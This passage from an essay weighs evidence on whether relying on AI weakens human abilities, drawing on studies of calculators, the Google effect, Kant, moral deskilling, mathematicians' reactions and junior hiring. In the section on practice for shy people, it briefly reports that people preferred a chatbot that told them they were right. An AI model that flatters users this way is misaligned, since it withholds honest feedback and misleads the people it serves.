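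By that standard, forgetting how to calculate loan interest would usually be harmless, but losing the ability to tell whether a partner treats you well would not. There is very little evidence, though, that AI causes this loss or makes people worse at flirting, listening or ending a relationship kindly. Neither Cheng's team nor Sharma's tested what people could do once the AI was taken away.

Dating skills also might not fade quickly, because people who let a chatbot write all their messages still have to talk when they meet, and most also talk to friends and colleagues every day. In the small model of practice and forgetting, their share of unaided practice rarely gets close to zero. The risk is probably greater for teenagers who are still learning to handle rejection and awkward silences, especially if they socialise mostly by text.

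### Practice for shy people

A chatbot might also help people gain social skills. A widower who last went on a date in 1985 could ask one to play a stranger in a café, then try out a few ways to start a conversation and find out which sound too much like interview questions. He would be using the chatbot as training wheels, as described in Danaher's IEET essay. Selinger's argument gives him no reason to stop, because he will do the talking himself when he meets someone.

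Letting AI write a shy person's first message may even help him if he would otherwise send nothing. That message might lead to an evening of real conversation, from which he would learn more than from another month of looking at profiles. It would help less if the chatbot kept writing for him until the date, because his match would then expect him to be much wittier than he is.

The support for this is mostly by analogy. Customer support agents seem to have learned good ways of talking to people from an AI's suggestions, but calming an angry customer isn't much like flirting. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred an AI that told them they were right, which suggests a problem with rehearsing, because a practice partner is useful only if it sometimes shows boredom or offence. A shy man who rehearses with a chatbot that praises all his jokes may feel more confident before a date without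 having learned which ones are funny.

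## Whether the freed effort makes up for the loss

Someone who stops writing her own messages or working out her own loan repayments frees up time and attention. If she uses them to learn something more valuable, she is better off even if the old ability fades. According to the no-compensation premise, this doesn't generally happen.

### The lump of cognition fallacy

The *lump of labour fallacy* is the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so each job one person takes leaves one fewer for everyone else. A new car factory, for example, creates work for mechanics and for the people who make their tools. Louis Anslow, who runs the Pessimists Archive, coined the name *lump of cognition fallacy* for the same mistake about thinking. In *The lump of cognition fallacy*, Masley uses the idea to dispute the belief that whatever a chatbot thinks through leaves its user with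 less to think about, arguing that thinking often gives people more to think about.

People don't call someone lazy for watching a film instead of imagining one, although others have invented the story, composed the music and designed the sets. Films can also prompt thought. After seeing *The Lord of the Rings* as a child, Masley thought about nothing else for days. Standard keyboard and supermarket layouts spare people from thinking about small things, so they can think about their friends or their work. Masley has chatbots search for sources, which he then reads and checks himself. He also follows recipes, which lets him cook more ambitious dishes. He suspects critics of a double standard, since few would mind if he had found the recipe on Google.

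The film is a weak example, because hardly anyone would otherwise have spent the evening composing a three-hour story. The search for sources is a better example, because Masley saves effort on a tedious step and puts it into reading, which probably teaches him more.

But even if the amount of thinking isn't fixed, the erosion argument holds if people don't use the effort they save to build an ability as good as the one they lose. A man who has AI translate his letters could learn the piano instead, but he may watch television. The economic argument has the same limit. An economy that loses weaving jobs may gain as many elsewhere, but a 55-year-old weaver may never find another job that pays as well.

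A reader commenting on Masley's essay makes a stronger case for delegation. The reader argues that people never have time for all the thinking they want to do, so urgent chores crowd out more important things. Someone who hands over her grocery planning wouldn't need to look for a use for the time, because she would already have other things she wants to think about.

### When outsourcing is bad

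Masley doesn't defend all outsourcing. He thinks it is bad to hand over thinking that:

1. builds tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words) that the person will need later, as homework does;
2. expresses care for someone, such as helping a partner with a problem;
3. is a valuable experience in itself, such as reflecting on a film after seeing it;
4. would be deceptive to fake, such as messages on a dating app; or
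5. concerns a problem that is vital to get right, when the person doesn't fully trust whoever would do the thinking.

Only the first condition is directly about ability, and accepting it means granting much of the opposing argument. The condition is also hard to apply in advance. A 15-year-old can't tell whether she will need algebra at 30, and a junior accountant may not realise that checking invoices is teaching her what a suspicious one looks like.

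In *Outsourcing thinking*, a January 2026 reply to Masley, the blogger Erik Johannes largely agrees with the list but argues that three of the conditions cover far more of life than Masley supposes. He thinks it is deceptive to fake personal communication of any kind, because people's choice of words is part of how others get to know them. He also counts planning a holiday or a party as a valuable experience, although AI companies advertise their chatbots as a way to avoid it. He thinks people learn a lot from repetitive work, too.

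Johannes learned as a piano student that dull work can supply the material for creative work. When he practised improvising jazz, he kept playing much the same riffs, and he decided that good improvisers must have an inborn gift. Then a tutor told him to memorise many existing tunes, because improvisers build new phrases from pieces of old ones. He sees a risk in skipping the dull work in his job too. A chatbot that did all his project administration would leave him more time for research, but he would feel less ownership of the project and have less to go on when making high-level decisions.

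This is a serious problem for the idea that people can give up lower skills and concentrate on higher ones, because the higher skills may depend on the lower ones. But not every dull task supports a higher skill, since a pianist can improvise well without tuning his own piano. Johannes gives no way to tell which tasks the higher skills depend on, and his evidence is mostly his own experience.

Johannes and Masley therefore disagree mainly about how much of what people hand over to AI meets the conditions. In the AP-NORC poll, for example, many American adults said they had used AI to search for information or write emails. Masley would probably accept most of the searches and many of the emails, while Johannes would object to any email whose reader expects to hear from a person.

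### Writing and memory

Masley also argues that people have handed mental work over to tools and institutions for thousands of years without running out of things to think about. The standard example is writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects to its invention. The king predicts that people who trust written marks will stop practising their memory and become forgetful, and that they will read many things without instruction and so seem wise while remaining mostly ignorant. Danaher, who quotes the passage in his IEET essay, observes that critics of such worries always point to it because the fear now seems quaint.

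The king was probably right that writing would weaken one skill. Storytellers in cultures without writing had to memorize long poems and genealogies, and few people who can read ever learn to do that. Nobody tested people's memories before and after writing spread, so we can't say how large the loss was. Writing also let people preserve knowledge more reliably and build on the ideas of authors they had never met. Danaher thinks books changed what was worth remembering without undermining memory in the way Socrates imagined. Margondai and colleagues note that people don't generally think literacy has diminished human cognition.

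So people seem to have more than made up for this loss, but not just by having less to remember. Children spend years learning to read and write, and a reader still has to follow the argument of a book herself. If a chatbot summarises the book and drafts her reply, she has much less to do.

### Calculators in school

The evidence on calculators is better, because researchers compared classes that used them with classes that didn't. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, looked more closely at the two meta-analyses that Margondai and colleagues cite, one covering older studies and the other newer ones. The table gives the average effect, in standard deviations, of using calculators in lessons. Each figure is based on only some of the studies.

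| What the test measured | Older studies | Newer studies |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, with a calculator | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Calculation, without a calculator | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |

Students who had used calculators in lessons did much better at calculation while they still had them. Without calculators, they did about as well as other students, or slightly better. On average, then, using calculators didn't erode their arithmetic.

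Students who used calculators also became better at solving problems. Ellington (2000) found this improvement even when students took the test without calculators, in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*, the dissertation behind the newer meta-analysis. This looks like real compensation, because classes that spent less effort on arithmetic got better at something else.

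The results depended on age. In the older studies, calculators lowered the unaided calculation scores of children aged about nine or ten by 0.15 standard deviations. In 2007 data from TIMSS, an international maths test, pupils of that age did worse in countries that allowed free use of calculators than in countries that restricted or banned it. But 13- and 14-year-olds did better in countries with free use than in countries with a ban. The TIMSS comparison is weaker evidence than the classroom studies because countries differ in many other ways. Still, both results make sense if younger children lose practice they need, while older ones already know how to calculate.

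Teaching made a difference too. In England's Calculator-Aware Number project, primary schools gave children calculators but also taught them to break numbers into parts and work in their heads. Hodgen and colleagues report that these pupils understood arithmetic better, calculated more fluently and used calculators less often than a comparison group.

Most of the newer studies tested students right after the teaching, and too few retested them later to show whether the skills lasted. Teachers also controlled how students used the time saved. Because a lesson has a fixed length, a teacher can fill the time calculators save with harder problems, but a student who finishes her homework early with ChatGPT can stop working.

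### The Google effect

Search engines are a closer precedent for chatbots, because people mostly use them without a teacher. In 2011 Sparrow and colleagues reported in *Science* that when people expect to be able to look information up, they remember it less well but remember better where to find it. This became known as the *Google effect*. If both findings are right, the better memory for sources would be some compensation for the worse memory for facts.

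Another claim in the same paper, that hard questions make people think of the internet, has not been replicated. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, then pressed a key to show what colour a word was. They responded more slowly to words such as "Google" after hard questions, as if these words distracted them. A large replication project found no such effect in 2018. Sparrow objected that the replicators had repeated words and used outdated computer terms, among other things. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*, changed the design to meet her objections and still found no effect among the 89 people he analysed. His data were five times as likely if the effect didn't exist than if it did.

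Experiments have given more support to the claim that people forget what they expect to look up. In *Internet use, users, and cognition*, people recalled more trivia statements when they believed the computer had erased them than when they believed it had saved them. Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman (2025), in *The cost of saving*, found something similar with pictures. Students looked at artworks on a screen and later had to pick out each one from a set of three similar images, so guessing would have given 33%. In one experiment, they got 76% right for artworks they had only viewed, 63% for those they had photographed and 54% for those they had saved as screenshots.

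There is less evidence that the freed effort makes up for the loss. *Internet use, users, and cognition* found no significant overall difference between how often people recalled the statements and how often they recalled the folders. Lurie and colleagues also describe a study by Soares and Storm in which people remembered things they had photographed less well even if they deleted the photos immediately, which left them with no copy to make up for the weaker memory. Soares and Storm suggest that people stop paying attention once they have taken a picture because they feel they have already taken in what they saw.

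These losses concern particular facts and pictures, not memory in general. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills, such as arithmetic, from basic abilities, such as attention and working memory. They expect people to lose skills that they hand over entirely to AI, but think basic abilities may be more resilient, because research on cognitive training has generally found that practice improves the practised task and little else.

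Studies of technology users also show no sign of a general decline. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering over 400,000 older adults, in which technology users had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. *Frequent internet use is associated with better episodic memory performance* (2024) reports a similar link for memory of past events. Neither result proves that technology protects the mind, since people whose memory is failing may stop using their devices.

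Training research gives less reason to expect that the freed effort will make up for the loss. If practice mainly improves the task a person practises, spare mental energy won't improve her thinking in general. She has to use that energy to learn something specific.

### When a tool changes which abilities matter

Danaher sets out an objection to Krakauer using the idea of a *cognitive ecology*, the social and physical environment in which people perform mental tasks. According to the objection, a new tool changes this environment and therefore which abilities people need, so the loss of one ability is weak evidence that they are worse off. The objection builds on Donald Norman's 1991 claim that cognitive artifacts change what the mind needs to do, rather than amplifying or replacing it. A to-do list, for example, doesn't improve its owner's memory. Instead of recalling her plans, she has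 to write the list, keep it somewhere and look at it at the right moment.

Calculators changed the value of estimation, since a student who can make a rough estimate will notice when the figure on the display is far too large. Some educators said in the 1980s that calculators had helped revive the teaching of estimation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*.

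The novelist R. Scott Bakker argued that all tools involve trade-offs, and that Krakauer can no more foresee what AI will do to human thought than Plato could foresee what writing would do to it. So, in Bakker's view, we can't tell whether a tool is bad just from knowing that it is competitive.

Bakker's point is a good reply to anyone who treats a lost skill as proof of harm. But optimists can't foresee the effects of AI either, so the point gives them no reason to expect that people will gain something as good as what they lose.

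Danaher replies that the objection works less well against specific claims, such as Selinger's about loving messages. He also warns that the success of earlier technologies doesn't guarantee the success of the next one. After writing spread, people found other rewarding mental work, but if machines become better than people at every mental task, there may be none left. Danaher suggests that people may be like flightless birds on an island, which do well only until a predator arrives. He thinks uncertainty about AI's effects is a poor reason to embrace it, though he doesn't conclude that people should reject it.

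This may be a problem even if AI isn't better at everything, as long as it learns new tasks faster than people do. Margondai and colleagues find that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above within one or two years. People usually take longer to become experts, so AI may overtake someone before she finishes retraining. She would be safer choosing work that AI is slow to master, which for now includes much work that requires judgement. People can also go on practising an ability after machines surpass them, as chess players have done for decades, though fewer may be able to earn a living from it.

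### What people do with the time they save

Even if there are better uses for the time, people have to take them up. In the small model of practice and forgetting, an expert who delegates nine tenths of her tasks sees her skill fall from 1 to 0.50 in a year. A novice can reach about 0.50 in the same time by doing a little over a fifth of her tasks unaided. If delegated tasks took up none of the expert's time, she could make up for her loss by spending about a quarter of the time she saved on a new, equally valuable skill. The exact share depends on the model's invented numbers, but the example shows that people might not need to use all the time they save to make up for the loss.

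Few researchers have directly measured what people do with the effort AI saves them. Cash and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Melumad and Yun in which people learned about a topic using either Google or an AI, then gave advice to a friend without any help. People who used Google had to open links and piece the information together, while the AI did this for its users. Although the AI users could have spent the saved effort on learning more, they spent less time learning, learned less and gave shorter advice, which was also rated less helpful.

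Less effort doesn't always mean less learning, though. KQED's *Recent studies on the Google effect add to evidence* describes a 2021 experiment in which people who were given information to read learned more than people who had to search for it online. The researchers concluded that people are less likely to store information in memory once they have seen how to find it again. A person who gets an answer from a chatbot may likewise assume she can always ask again.

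In Strömberg and colleagues' study, Chinese students who used AI finished their homework faster but fell behind other students in exams. If AI caused the gap, the time they saved didn't make up for it at school, though they may have gained in ways that exams don't measure, such as sleeping more. When Contractor and Reyes's students saved time on writing, they spent it reading, but they had little else to do during the session. People may be more likely to spend saved time learning when they can't leave early, as in a maths lesson with calculators, but these studies differ too much to establish that.

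AI could free people at work to do more of what it does badly, such as deciding what needs doing and checking the results. Margondai and colleagues find experimental evidence for this shift, but little sign of it in labour-market data so far. Many workers in the Northeastern survey said AI saved them time, but they didn't necessarily spend that time learning, and workers often can't choose how to use it. If AI saves a translator two hours a day, her agency may send her more machine translations to correct, so she doesn't practise anything new.

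## Why losing an ability matters if the AI stays available

Few people today can shoe a horse, and hardly anyone minds, because cars made the skill unnecessary for most people. If AI makes other skills unnecessary, perhaps nobody should mind losing those either. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) recalls that when he was a student in the 1980s, people who went to the library for one book often found a more useful one on the same shelf. He calls this a treasured way of discovering things, but he hasn't been to a library for decades.

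Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the same point about navigation in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Working out longitude was once a major scientific problem, and progress on it could bring large rewards. GPS now gives anyone their position without expertise, and people don't mourn the old skill.

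These examples challenge the value premise, which holds that losing an ability is a harm even if the AI stays available. There are reasons to keep a skill, since the machine might break down and society needs some people who can check its work, but these reasons get weaker as machines improve.

### A perfect AI

Suppose that Ana, whose unaided translation score fell to 45, gets an AI that is always right, costs nothing and never breaks down. No company can alter it or see what she tells it. She will have it for the rest of her life, so it will never matter how well she translates without it. Has she lost anything?

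Suppose a woman relies on AI to translate Spanish and gradually forgets the language. If she only ever wanted to get business letters translated, she probably hasn't lost much. But she may have lost a lot if she also wanted to read García Márquez in Spanish or joke with her husband's grandmother.

The example is unrealistic, but it sets aside every harm that a better AI would prevent. "Always right" also has a clear meaning only for some questions. An AI can be right about rents in Madrid, but whether Ana should move there depends partly on what she wants from her life. Even if the AI could predict what she would decide after a year of thinking, she wouldn't have done that thinking herself.

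### Steps to other abilities

Some abilities matter because people need them to learn others. A child who knows why 1/3 + 1/4 is 7/12 can use the same method to add 1/x and 1/y. If she has only ever read the answer off a screen, she will find algebra much harder.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes learning something useful from a problem he failed to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two positive cubes never add up to another cube, and that the same holds for all higher powers. He began by writing down the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those differences:

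| Row | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6 |

He found that every list of powers eventually gives a row of identical numbers. For cubes the number is 6, or 3 × 2 × 1, and for fourth powers it is 24, or 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. He hadn't proved the theorem, but when his teachers later covered such sequences, he understood them much better than he would have without those hours of play.

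This is one gifted man's memory from half a century ago, and he warns that he has partly reconstructed it. But it fits the experiments on effort and learning. If a perfect AI had told the boy why his differences are never cubes, he might have stopped looking at them, although it could instead have asked him what he noticed.

The weakness of this argument is that a perfect AI can do the algebra too. If people need fractions only for algebra, and algebra only for engineering that the AI now does, then they no longer need either one. Fractions still matter to someone who wants to understand physics, but then their value comes from helping that person understand it.

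Learning fractions keeps a child's options open, which is part of the reason the ability matters even if the AI stays available. A 60-year-old who has forgotten her algebra has probably lost much less.

### Making one's own decisions

Immanuel Kant's *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) defines enlightenment as people's emergence from a self-imposed immaturity, meaning the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. Kant blamed this immaturity on laziness and cowardice. If he has "a book that thinks for me", a pastor to act as his conscience and a physician to choose his diet, he wrote, "I have no need to think, if only I can pay". He added that people grow fond of this condition, and that they really are unable to think for themselves at first because nobody has ever let them try. Krook's benevolent AGI would play the same role for everyone as the book, the pastor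 and the physician in Kant's example.

Read literally, Kant seems to want people to be their own doctors. *Kant on Enlightenment*, a draft chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, argues that this is too drastic, since paying experts is efficient, but that his point about conscience is more convincing. It also notes that Kant was willing to take other people's word on matters of fact, such as a death reported in letters. On the reading it favours, his objection to relying on others applied only to questions that people can settle by reason alone, which for him included moral questions.

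A woman who has to decide whether her father should move into a care home can rely on the perfect AI to tell her what the home costs and how fast his illness will progress. If she also asks it whether he should go and does what it says, she is still responsible for the decision. Kant thought a clergyman couldn't take over responsibility for what a member of his congregation did, and an AI can't take it over for her either. When her father asks why he has to leave his house, he will want a better reason than the AI's recommendation.

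But putting her autonomy ahead of her father's welfare could seem self-indulgent. If the AI knows what is best for him, she has a strong reason to follow its advice.

But she can follow good advice and still think. The chapter on Kant distinguishes two of his images of immaturity. A toddler in a baby walker isn't strictly walking at all, and the woman is like that toddler if she accepts the AI's verdict without its reasons. A child on leading-strings (reins for small children) walks but lets an adult steer, which is like understanding the AI's reasons but never daring to disagree. She can avoid both by asking for the reasons and deciding whether they persuade her.

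Delegating can also be an autonomous choice. A man who doesn't care what he eats on weekdays and lets an AI plan his dinners still runs his own life. Kant was more critical of delegation, and told a story about a scholar who, when his servant screamed that a room was on fire, replied that such things were his wife's concern. The reply is absurd because the house is burning, but it would have been reasonable if the servant had asked about curtains. Autonomy seems to require that people make the important decisions themselves and can take back the ones they delegate.

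This argument gives people more reason to keep taking part in judgements than to keep their skills. The exception is when someone wants to take a decision back from the AI but no longer knows how to make it.

### Moral skill

Some philosophers think acting well is a skill. Brian Patrick Green's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Green credits the idea to Shannon Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014). Vallor compares the risk with what happened to machinists and artisans when automation reduced the economic value of their know-how. She thinks people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, and that they acquire those skills through repeated practice. Her examples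 include automated weapons and social robots.

A new manager who has to tell employees that they are losing their jobs may learn, after doing it herself a few times, to notice when someone has stopped taking in what she is saying, or to wait before she mentions the paperwork. She learns none of this if an AI sends the news for her.

A perfect AI could instead speak to her through an earpiece and tell her when to pause. The employee might then have a better meeting than he would with a clumsy beginner. However, the consideration wouldn't come from her. Selinger makes a similar complaint about automated affection. The employee may not mind, but her children probably would if she needed the earpiece at home.

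Vallor doesn't treat moral deskilling as inevitable. She thinks the same technologies could help people build moral skills, but that market and cultural forces were not pushing in that direction.

Whether AI has this effect is an open question. The *TWCF Project Description*, from the Humanising Machine Intelligence research programme at the Australian National University, asks whether automating moral decisions will diminish moral skill, and proposes to investigate using philosophy, social psychology and computer science. A study like the comparison of Ana and Ben would be difficult, because examiners who agree on how to mark a translation may disagree about what someone owes her father. It would be easier to measure simpler parts of the skill, such as whether a person notices that someone in a conversation is upset.

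### Understanding and achievement

A perfect AI is less far-fetched in mathematics, because computers can check proofs and AI has already solved major open problems. In the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, object to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of "conceptual understanding and insight".

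In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians discussed and simplified the proof until, ideally, it reached a textbook that students could follow. Now an AI can produce a proof without anyone learning what a person once had to learn to find it. The medallists also say that they often choose problems to develop their students' skills, and a student who gets the answer from a chatbot misses that practice, even if the answer is right.

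Nguyen replies that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they don't fully understand. For example, the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups was too long for any one person to absorb. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and expects AI to make people think harder about what is worth understanding.

But when a mathematician uses a colleague's theorem, the colleague usually understands it, whereas the medallists fear that nobody will understand what the machines prove. A perfect AI could address this fear by explaining its proofs very well. People could then understand as much as they were willing to work for, though it is unclear how many would do that work when they no longer had to.

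Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. He thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum between those who solve problems mainly to understand and those who seek understanding mainly to solve problems. He didn't want to imply that he or people in the second group had the wrong temperament.

Even a mathematician who never uses AI loses the chance to be the first to solve a problem once an AI has solved it. This isn't deskilling, because she can solve problems as well as ever. She can also keep solving them for her own satisfaction, just as people still play chess although computers play it better. That will be enough for some mathematicians, but others will feel that they are doing exercises with known answers.

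A mathematician writing in Boston Review suggests that "understanding" is partly a more respectable name for the pleasure of the work. In one year, nine out of ten applications from the mathematician's department to the US National Science Foundation used the word "understand" in their abstracts. Pleasure is a good reason to do mathematics, but a weaker reason for the public to fund it.

### The capacity to care

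Most of these arguments weaken somewhat as the AI gets better, but one by the philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, gets stronger. Rousse starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning about human *enfeeblement*. Russell fears that as machines take over more work, people will lose the know-how to maintain their own civilisation and end up like passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Rousse thinks the greater danger is that people will stop caring about anything.

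He uses "care" to mean that things matter to people and draw them into action, whether or not they feel affection. This kind of care is morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care about their operation as much as the staff of Médecins Sans Frontières care about theirs. He sees care as a set of skills that people can develop, and briefly describes four of them.

The first is *receptivity*, or openness to concerns a person wasn't looking for, as when people fall in love before weighing the advantages. Rousse thinks that dating apps work against this by presenting people as a menu. *Linguistic articulation* means turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words that others can act on. Once women had the phrase "sexual harassment", they could better recognise mistreatment at work and organise against it. Rousse fears that people who let AI draft their positions and arguments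 will skip this step and never become committed to what the draft says.

*Commitment under uncertainty* means devoting oneself to a project or relationship that might fail. An AI that always recommends the safest option could train people out of taking such risks. *Conscientious coordination* means making requests and promises, keeping those promises, and putting things right after someone lets the others down. If AI agents arrange everyone's meetings and send everyone's apologies, people get less practice at this.

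Rousse argues that these skills need constant practice because nobody ever finishes caring about something. A parent or a gardener always has more to do. He therefore proposes judging an AI system by four questions:

1. Does it expand or narrow what its users are open to?
2. Does it support or replace their work of putting a concern into words?
3. Does it help them see what they are committing to, or does its recommendation take the place of the commitment?
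4. Does it strengthen the ways people coordinate with each other, or bypass them?

Even a perfect AI would do badly on these questions if it gave people whatever they asked for, because they would get so little practice. It might do well if, for instance, it asked a tenant what bothers her about her flat before drafting her letter to the landlord.

Rousse's paper reports no data, so his claim that care will weaken is a hypothesis. Researchers could test parts of it. They might recruit many volunteer groups, randomly assign half to let AI agents handle their requests, reminders and apologies for six months, then take the agents away and count how many promises people in both halves kept. To test articulation, they could ask people used to having AI write their complaints to explain in person what they wanted and why. Receptivity would be harder to test, because someone who isn't moved by anything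 for a month may simply have encountered little that would move them.

Surveys alone couldn't show whether AI made people care less, and researchers would also have to look beyond the activity people gave up. If a woman lets AI plan her meals because she would rather rehearse with her band, she cares less about cooking but not less overall. If heavy AI users kept up their friendships and stuck with difficult projects as well as similar people who used it less, that would count against Rousse's view. The people in Sharma and colleagues' study who regretted sending AI-written romantic messages still cared about the relationship.

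### Choosing ease and gaining access

A cleaner with two jobs may have AI plan her family's meals and write to the school, and this isn't obviously a mistake. Nobody can develop every ability, and most people give up sewing or singing without living any worse for it. She may be tired, though Kant might have called her lazy. Her choice is reasonable if she knows what she is giving up and can change her mind. But these conditions don't always hold. People often don't notice that they are learning less, as happened with the students in Bastani's study, and children can't judge what they will miss as adults.

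AI gives some people abilities they would otherwise lack. A blind woman who has an AI read out her post no longer needs her neighbour to do it, so she has more privacy. A man with severe dyslexia who used to dictate his letters to his sister can now write to his doctor without his sister knowing what is wrong with him. Both have become more independent by Kant's standard, because they rely less on the people who used to help them. Comparing their unaided scores from before and after they started using AI would miss most of these gains.

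Second-language speakers are in a similar position. A Brazilian biologist may have better ideas than a British rival and still lose a grant because her English is awkward. If AI corrects her English, the reviewers can judge her ideas. She may learn less English as a result, which would matter if she moved to Britain and wanted to make friends, but she should be the one to weigh that loss. Banning AI to protect everyone's writing skills would hurt her more than the British biologist, who never needed help with English.

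The British biologist might support such a rule because his fluent English currently gives him an advantage. People who defend a skill are often defending the status of those who have it, sometimes without realising. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) finds it disturbing that economists may soon carry fewer economic ideas in their heads because an AI can give them the answer, and he admits that much of his own status depends on those ideas. He still expects the benefits to economics to be enormous.

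A selfish motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and both sides could have one. The medallists won their prizes partly by solving hard problems, and Nguyen works for a company that builds AI. A fairer question is whether mathematicians act on the values they profess. In the same *Proofs and Prompts* post as Nguyen, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities judge young researchers by their publication lists. He thinks it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

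Cowen notes that mathematicians are free to pay and promote people for explaining results an AI has already proved. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, similarly propose that hiring depend more on talks, discussion and oral exams, and less on papers alone. Such changes would protect understanding, even if they somewhat disadvantaged the people who now gain most from publishing.

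### Sorting abilities by their value

To find out why an ability matters, we can imagine that a perfect AI guarantees the result and ask what a person without the ability would still be missing. She might need that ability in order to learn another one, or have to answer to someone for the decision. Other people might want the care or attention to come from her. She might also value understanding something or doing it herself. The table applies this test to four examples.

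| Ability | Main value | What a perfect AI would leave missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shoeing a horse | The result | Nothing for most owners, but a great deal for a farrier who loves the craft |
| Adding fractions | A step to algebra | Options for a child, and little for an adult who has no use for algebra |
| Deciding on a father's care | Responsibility and moral skill | Her own reasons, and practice at weighing his wishes against his safety |
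| Proving a theorem | Understanding and achievement | The insight, unless she studies the proof, and the chance to be first |

These reasons also suggest how much of a task a person can delegate. The horse's owner can leave the whole task to someone else. The daughter can delegate the research on care homes but not the final decision. A child can let a calculator add fractions once she understands the method.

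The same ability can belong in different rows for different people. Ana's Spanish is like shoeing a horse if she needs it only for business letters, but she will have to speak it herself if she wants to joke with her husband's grandmother.

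## Effects on society and on the checking of AI

One person can sensibly give up an ability that a society still needs some people to have. A radiologist who lets AI read most of her scans can ask a colleague when she doubts a result. But if every radiologist in the country relies on AI this much for twenty years, she may have no colleague left who can help.

Competition could push firms to delegate work to AI, and beginners' jobs would disappear. Fewer people would then become experts, and eventually too few would be able to tell when the AI is wrong.

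### Why firms might stop training people

Suppose a law firm spends £40,000 training a junior lawyer, who does £30,000 worth of routine work along the way, so training her costs the firm £10,000 overall. Once trained, she will earn her employer £60,000 more than it pays her. Half of all trainees leave for rival firms, so the firm can expect to get back £30,000. That is more than the £10,000 cost, so it hires her.

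Then AI starts doing the routine work for almost nothing. Training a junior now costs the firm the full £40,000 and brings back only £30,000, so it stops hiring juniors, and its rivals do the same. They would all be better off if they all kept training, because each trained lawyer is still worth £60,000 to whoever employs her. But if only one firm keeps training, its rivals can hire some of the lawyers it paid to train.

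These numbers are invented, and real firms may delegate for other reasons, such as convenience. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms, 62% of which had adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot by mid-2025. Most adopters bought it for the majority of their technical staff. This shows that firms adopted the tool quickly, but not that competition made them do so.

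### Fewer jobs for beginners

The evidence on beginners' jobs is better. Raymond and Dillon used the dates on which firms reviewed their existing contracts with GitHub, rather than simply comparing firms with and without Copilot, because the early adopters were already hiring more people before it came out. Firms found it easier to buy Copilot during a review, and they had set the review dates before Copilot existed, so the timing probably had nothing to do with their hiring plans.

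A year after their reviews, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still awaiting review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. From these figures, Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced technical hiring by 29% at the firms that adopted it because of a review. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Firms did not lay off more people, but they became choosier about experienced engineers, whose potential experience at hiring rose by about 1.3 years.

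This is strong evidence that Copilot caused the fall. The reviews did not affect the hiring of accountants, for example, as they would have if firms had just been cutting budgets. But the study covers large firms, and the people they turned away may have found jobs at smaller ones. Junior hiring also did not clearly change in technical jobs that involve less coding.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records to study employment beyond programming. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the least exposed. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. It came mostly from reduced hiring,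 and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks.

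A general slowdown in hiring could also produce part of the pattern. Workers aged 22 to 25 soon leave that age group, so it shrinks quickly when firms hire fewer newcomers, even if they cut junior and senior hiring equally. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Iscenko and Millet that supports this explanation. They found that in the most exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior jobs had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. This possibility weakens the payroll evidence more than Raymond and Dillon's, because the firms they studied all faced the same economy but held their reviews at different times.

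Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in summer 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both findings could be true, since a graduate who hoped to write software but now works in a shop counts as employed, even though she isn't learning to be a software engineer.

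In a survey of managers reported in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 63% expected AI to have no effect on their entry-level hiring over the next two years, 31.3% expected it to decrease hiring and 5.5% expected it to increase hiring.

### Who learns from whom

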